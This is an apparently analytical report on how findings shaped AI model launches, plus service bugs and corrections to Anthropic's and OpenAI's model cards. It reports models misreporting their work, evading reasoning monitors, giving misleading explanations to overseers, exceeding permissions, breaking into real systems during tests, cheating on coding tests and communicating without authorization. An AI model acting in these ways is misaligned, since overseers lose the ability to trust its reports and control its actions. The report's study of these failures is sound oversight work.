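The new version still did not always report its work honestly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Leaving out an obstacle may be much less serious than misstating what one has done. Still, OpenAI stopped one launch partly because of how the model reported its work, then went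 ahead with another seven weeks later after finding a related weakness. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so without the rates for the scrapped and released versions, readers can't tell whether the faults had become less common or OpenAI had become more willing to accept them.

### The Axios report on unreleased models, November 2026

Later in November, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, the sources described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said the models had been difficult, and at times impossible, to control during tests.

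Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of its sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some feared that executives would put profit first.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also reports that Anthropic had delayed an early stage of a recent model's training to strengthen security.

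These warnings are harder to assess than the emails at OpenAI. The sources are anonymous, and the accounts don't give a model, test or date for the loss of control. Business Today describes the sources as people familiar with internal discussions, so some may not be employees. Daily Sabah says "many" employees have doubts about releasing the models and Business Today says "some" do, but two dozen sources can't show how common an opinion is at companies with thousands of staff. The claims about hidden reasoning are more credible than the rest because OpenAI had already reported related problems in its released models.

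Anthropic's reply also shows a weakness in relying on launch decisions. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so no decision about their public release could have prevented the attack. Staff who worry about what a model does inside the company need someone with the authority to stop a test or a training run. The two OpenAI employees asked executives to improve the monitoring while the executives were thinking about release dates.

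### Which findings changed a launch

Only two of the findings below kept a model from general release.

| Finding | Form | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o felt "slightly off" | Impressions of expert testers | Behavior toward users | Launched, then withdrawn within days |
| Mythos Preview could break into major software | Successful attacks | Cybersecurity | No general release |
| Fable 5 regressed on suicide and self-harm | Evaluation finding | Behavior toward users | Launched, with instructions in the system prompt |
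| OpenAI monitored its tests poorly | Employees' emails | Security inside the company | Tests continued |
| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less | Test results | Monitoring | Launched, with the problem disclosed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions and misreported its work | Instances seen in internal tests | Obedience and honesty | Not released |
| Unreleased models hid their reasoning | Anonymous accounts | Control inside the company | Companies said they might slow releases |

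In these cases, neither a test score nor an impression was enough on its own to stop a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though test results showed that it was harder to monitor. The two findings that did stop a launch were both about specific things a model had done, such as breaking into a browser or continuing without permission. This kind of evidence lets an executive see what went wrong, which a score often doesn't, and it is harder to dismiss than an impression.

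On balance, subject seems to have mattered more than form, at least where someone outside the company could be attacked. Anthropic had solid evidence about both Mythos Preview's hacking and Fable 5's regression, but only the hacking kept a model from the public. OpenAI's two behavior cases suggest that form mattered too, because the company overruled testers' impressions of GPT-4o in 2025 but acted on its safety team's observations of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. However, OpenAI had also changed its rules by then, and a summer of break-ins had made a model that exceeds its permissions look like a security risk.

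The launch decisions probably also depended on which remedies were available. Anthropic could change Fable 5's instructions without delaying its release. It had no such fix for Mythos Preview's hacking skills in April, so it limited who could use the model. A reliability engineer's finding is more like the Fable 5 regression, because a company can always respond by telling customers to keep a person in charge. Even a well-supported finding is then likely to end up as a sentence in the model card.

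This evidence comes from a few cases at two companies, and they are a biased sample. The emails at OpenAI became news because serious incidents followed. If other employees sent equally worried emails and nothing happened, reporters had little reason to write about them, so staff warnings look more accurate than they are. Staff may also have more influence than these cases suggest, because there is no public record when an engineer reports a fault and it gets fixed.

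Companies also have a reason to publicize a launch they stopped for safety, while other decisions not to release a model can be routine. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily but the company had no plans to sell. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Some of those may have had faults that would have stopped a launch, but Anthropic didn't have to decide that because it never planned to launch them.

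## Faults found after release and corrections to the cards

The tests in a model card mostly examine the model's weights. Customers use a service that also includes the chips those weights run on, the software that routes requests and picks words, and a system prompt and settings that the developer can change at any time. Some cards include limited tests of these other parts. In the card for Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. But a card can't cover changes made after it is published, and Anthropic has twice had to explain why Claude got worse for weeks while its weights stayed the same.

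### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, and it wants users to get the same quality whichever chip or service they use. In early August 2025, some users began to complain about bad answers. At first Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping bugs.

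| Bug | What it did | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4 | August 5 until September 4, later on some platforms |
| Corrupted output | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 at the latest |
| Faulty word selection | Sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Late August until September 4 to 12 |

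Anthropic gives the share of requests affected only for the routing bug. The bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

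A small share of requests can affect that many people because each person sends so many. At 0.8% per request, someone who sends 45 requests has a chance of 1 − 0.992^45, or about 30%, of hitting the bug at least once. In practice the misrouted requests were concentrated among fewer people, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. The share of requests affected also depended on where the customer had bought access. It peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, so two companies that read the same card and chose the same model could have had quite different error rates in August.

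The third bug affected how the servers choose tokens. To produce each word, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks at random among the most likely ones. Claude is too big for one chip, so tens of chips have to work together to identify those tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. Engineers later found a cause. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first.

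In August 2025 Anthropic fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing it had dealt with the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic has since switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method.

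The engineers had settled on one cause when there were two, which is the habit that Anthropic's reliability team later criticized in Mythos Preview.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy, and a rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of a benchmark's 500 tasks, with one request per task, and a bug ruins 0.8% of requests. The expected score falls from 80% to about 79.4%. The standard error of such a score is

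√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points,

so chance alone moves it by about three times as much as the bug does. The real effect was probably smaller still, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A bug that ruined 16% of requests would be easy to see, but only if the tests ran through the same routing software at the time. Anthropic has promised to run quality tests continuously on its real production systems, which it says will catch faults like this one.

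Users noticed the bugs before the tests detected them, but their reports were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, while other customers saw nothing wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to its servers.

Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. They limit when engineers can read customers' conversations, especially ones that customers haven't sent in as feedback. The engineers knew that people were unhappy but often couldn't read the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening these privacy controls. One advantage of internal use before a release is that researchers can read their colleagues' sessions and see what the model did.

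### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the second episode, in which three product changes between March 4 and April 16, 2026, made Claude Code worse. The changes also affected two related products, but not customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API. Anthropic gives no figures for how many requests or users were affected.

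The first change was a deliberate one, to the Claude Code setting for how much effort the model puts into thinking. The default for Opus 4.6 was "high", but the program seemed to freeze for some users, so on March 4 Anthropic lowered it to "medium". Its own tests had suggested that answers would be slightly worse but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company changed it back. The tests may have measured the loss of quality quite well, but they couldn't measure how much people would mind. Between those dates, any benchmark score measured at high effort applied to a setting that most users no longer had.

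The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic tried to save time and money by clearing old reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the software cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working without its earlier reasoning, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug probably also made people hit their usage limits sooner.

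This change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. When it later ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty change with all the relevant code available, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

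The third change, released with Opus 4.7 on April 16, was a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

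Many staff were using a version of Claude Code for trying out new features instead of the public version. This is the most important detail for the use of engineers' feedback, because an engineer's report before a release is evidence about the model in that engineer's setup. Customers may get the same weights with a different prompt, a different default or a bug that nobody inside the company can see. The reliability engineers' paragraph in the Mythos Preview card doesn't describe their setup, so the partners could have found the model better or worse at handling outages than the engineers did.

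Anthropic promised several remedies:

- More staff will use exactly the version that customers have.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of tests for each model.
- Changes that might make the model less intelligent will also get a "soak period", in which the company watches a change for a while before going further.
- Such changes will reach users gradually.

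The prompt tests would probably have caught the word limits, and wider use of the public version might have exposed the forgetting bug. The last two remedies work only if somebody first recognizes that a change might affect intelligence, and Anthropic saw the March 26 change as an efficiency improvement. The promise about prompts also covers only Claude Code, although Anthropic relies on claude.ai's system prompt for safety fixes, such as the one for Fable 5's regression on suicide and self-harm.

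Willison (2026) noted that the many complaints reflected real problems, though the models themselves did not cause them. In LeadDev, Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, called the retrospective constructive but pointed out that it appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

### Corrections to published cards

Cards contain mistakes too. Anthropic corrects them by editing the published document and adding an entry to a changelog at the front. The table gives some of the more informative entries.

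| Document | Published | Corrected | Original statement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 card | May 2025 | September 2, 2025 | Told not to cheat on impossible tasks, Opus 4 did so 5% of the time and Sonnet 4 10% | 19% and 7% |
| Mythos Preview card | April 7, 2026 | April 8 | A quotation from Mythos Preview | Removed, because Opus 4.6 had written it |
| Mythos Preview risk report | April 7, 2026 | April 10 | Staged attacks tested the monitoring system | They tested one key component of it |
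| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | June 9, 2026 | June 11 | Fable 5 did best on a business simulation at "max" effort | It did best at "high" effort |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | June 9, 2026 | June 25 | The summary gave alignment risk as "low" | "Very low", to match the detailed section |

The misattributed quotation is trivial in itself, but Anthropic had printed it in the same chapter of staff impressions as the reliability engineers' paragraph. Outsiders could hardly have caught the mistake, because they had nothing to compare the quotation with. If a benchmark score is wrong, someone with access to the model may get a different result. The mistake also shows that staff can mix up two models, and snapshots of one model are surely easier to confuse. It is reassuring that somebody at Anthropic noticed within a day.

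The Opus 4 correction matters more because it reverses a conclusion. Anthropic had given Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 coding tasks that they couldn't honestly complete, for example because a test had a bug, and counted how often they cheated to make the tests pass. Without special instructions, both models cheated 51% of the time. An instruction not to cheat worked better on Opus 4 in the original figures, but in the corrected ones it cut cheating by a factor of about 2.7 for Opus 4 and 7.3 for Sonnet 4. In the September version of the card, Anthropic corrected the numbers but left the caption beneath them unchanged, including its claims that Opus 4 did best with the instruction, that its cheating fell by a factor of more than nine, and that it may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4. A developer who read the caption but skipped the footnote could easily choose the wrong model.

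Anthropic published the correct figures on August 5 in an addendum for Opus 4.1, but the original card showed the wrong ones for four more weeks.

A model card sometimes reports a fault in the previous one. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its software had been limiting models to a context (the text a model can take into account at once) of 200,000 tokens, even if they could handle a million. The company reran its AI research tests on Opus 4.6 and published the new scores in the Mythos Preview card, where it said that its earlier determinations had not changed.

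That is plausible, because models had largely outgrown these tests by then. Still, a bug that lowers a model's scores on them makes the model look safer than it is. An artificially low score for the old model would also exaggerate the new one's improvement. Anthropic doesn't print the old scores beside the new ones, so readers have to compare two cards to see whether the bug made much difference.

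Other changelog entries reflect changes to the product. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic altered a safeguard meant to stop people from using the model to develop competing frontier models, and rewrote the card's description of it. The company kept some discussion of the first version in the chapter on model welfare. Without that discussion and the changelog, readers would have had no sign that early customers had used the model with a different safeguard.

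### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI tends to publish a new document. After changing ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to respond better to people in distress, OpenAI issued an addendum to the GPT-5 card that compared the new version with the one from August 15. This is a clear improvement on its handling of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, which had no card. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduces another model, GPT-5.2, rather than correcting the earlier card as its title suggests.

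Unlike an edited card, an addendum preserves the original for comparison. But people who open the original may never learn of the addendum, a problem Anthropic ran into with Opus 4.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI also edits old cards. The archive ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a change to the GPT-5 card's web page in August 2026 but withdrew the record in October. ConductAtlas' *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) explains that the text was the same in both captures, and that its software had mistaken elements such as menus and page titles for part of the card. Google's practice is no clearer. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a card has been edited by watching its web page, which is a good reason for developers to keep changelogs.

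METR's method avoids most of these problems. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report while the company was preparing an updated version. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on how the two differ, and promised to revise the review again if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinions.

### Corrections and changed judgments

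In June 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to correct a mistake in the card's summary, not because its opinion had changed. In September, it rated Fable 5.1's risk as "low", which did reflect a change of opinion. Both summaries originally listed the risk as "low", so a reader comparing those versions would have concluded that the company's assessment was the same.

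Incidents over the summer led to the new rating. On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to it. METR agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online in one of the institute's own tests, where it had intentionally been given internet access. In all these tests, the models were deliberately running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

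Anthropic first raised the rating in its August risk report. In the Fable 5.1 card, it says the change reflects greater uncertainty and that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Mowshowitz thinks the incidents weaken the arguments themselves. Anthropic relies partly on the claim that its monitoring would reveal seriously misaligned models, yet it found the break-ins only through a large review of old tests, which it began after the incidents at OpenAI. This objection seems right, because the break-ins are direct evidence of what the company can overlook, though they may be weak evidence of the models' goals.

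The August report also revised an older rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a software flag meant for internal use switched off the biological weapons filters for about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The flag also switched off the logging of suspicious requests, so nobody was alerted. Anthropic later had Claude search the conversations. Staff read the 62 flagged ones that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate attack exercises, plus a sample of the attack exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

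This revision falls between a correction and a changed judgment. Anthropic presumably believed its February rating, which was not a misprint, but had based it on a service whose filters it wrongly thought were working.

Faults in training can also be discovered late. Mowshowitz quotes an admission in the August report that software scoring the models during training sometimes had access to their reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. This affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and smaller shares for three other models. Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks. The finding is relevant to anyone using an earlier card to judge how far to trust a model's written reasoning.

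### Where service faults belong

Customers consult a card when they choose a model, and it stays available afterwards, so there is a case for recording service faults in it. But the bugs of August 2025 affected up to five models and lasted a few weeks, so Anthropic would have had to edit several cards to describe problems it had already fixed. After a year or two of such edits, the permanent weaknesses would be hard to find among the old faults.

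A status page, where a company posts short updates on its service, is much faster. But its entries are less reliable, because engineers write them before they know what happened. In a notice quoted by Willison (2025) on September 9, 2025, Anthropic said it had resolved a bug affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, it added in *Model output quality* (2025) that the bug had also affected Opus 3.

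An incident report can explain what caused a fault and what the company will do differently. Anthropic published both of its reports late, 43 days after the first bug in 2025 and 50 days after the first change in 2026. They were voluntary, since American laws on incident reporting cover only much more serious events. In 2025, Anthropic said it doesn't usually share this much technical detail. A good report can also reveal whether staff noticed the problem early. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar cites OpenAI's acknowledgment that one of its teams noticed models communicating without authorization in late May, but nobody escalated the finding.

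The most sensible arrangement is to use the status page during an incident, publish a report afterwards, and add a dated note to the card if the fault changes what readers should conclude from it. The 2025 routing bug wouldn't need a note, but the context bug would because it affected scores in a card, as would the missing biological filters because cards describe them as protection. A card should also state the effort setting, system prompt and software used for each test and for any staff impressions. Customers could then at least tell whether they have the same product that Anthropic's engineers were writing about.
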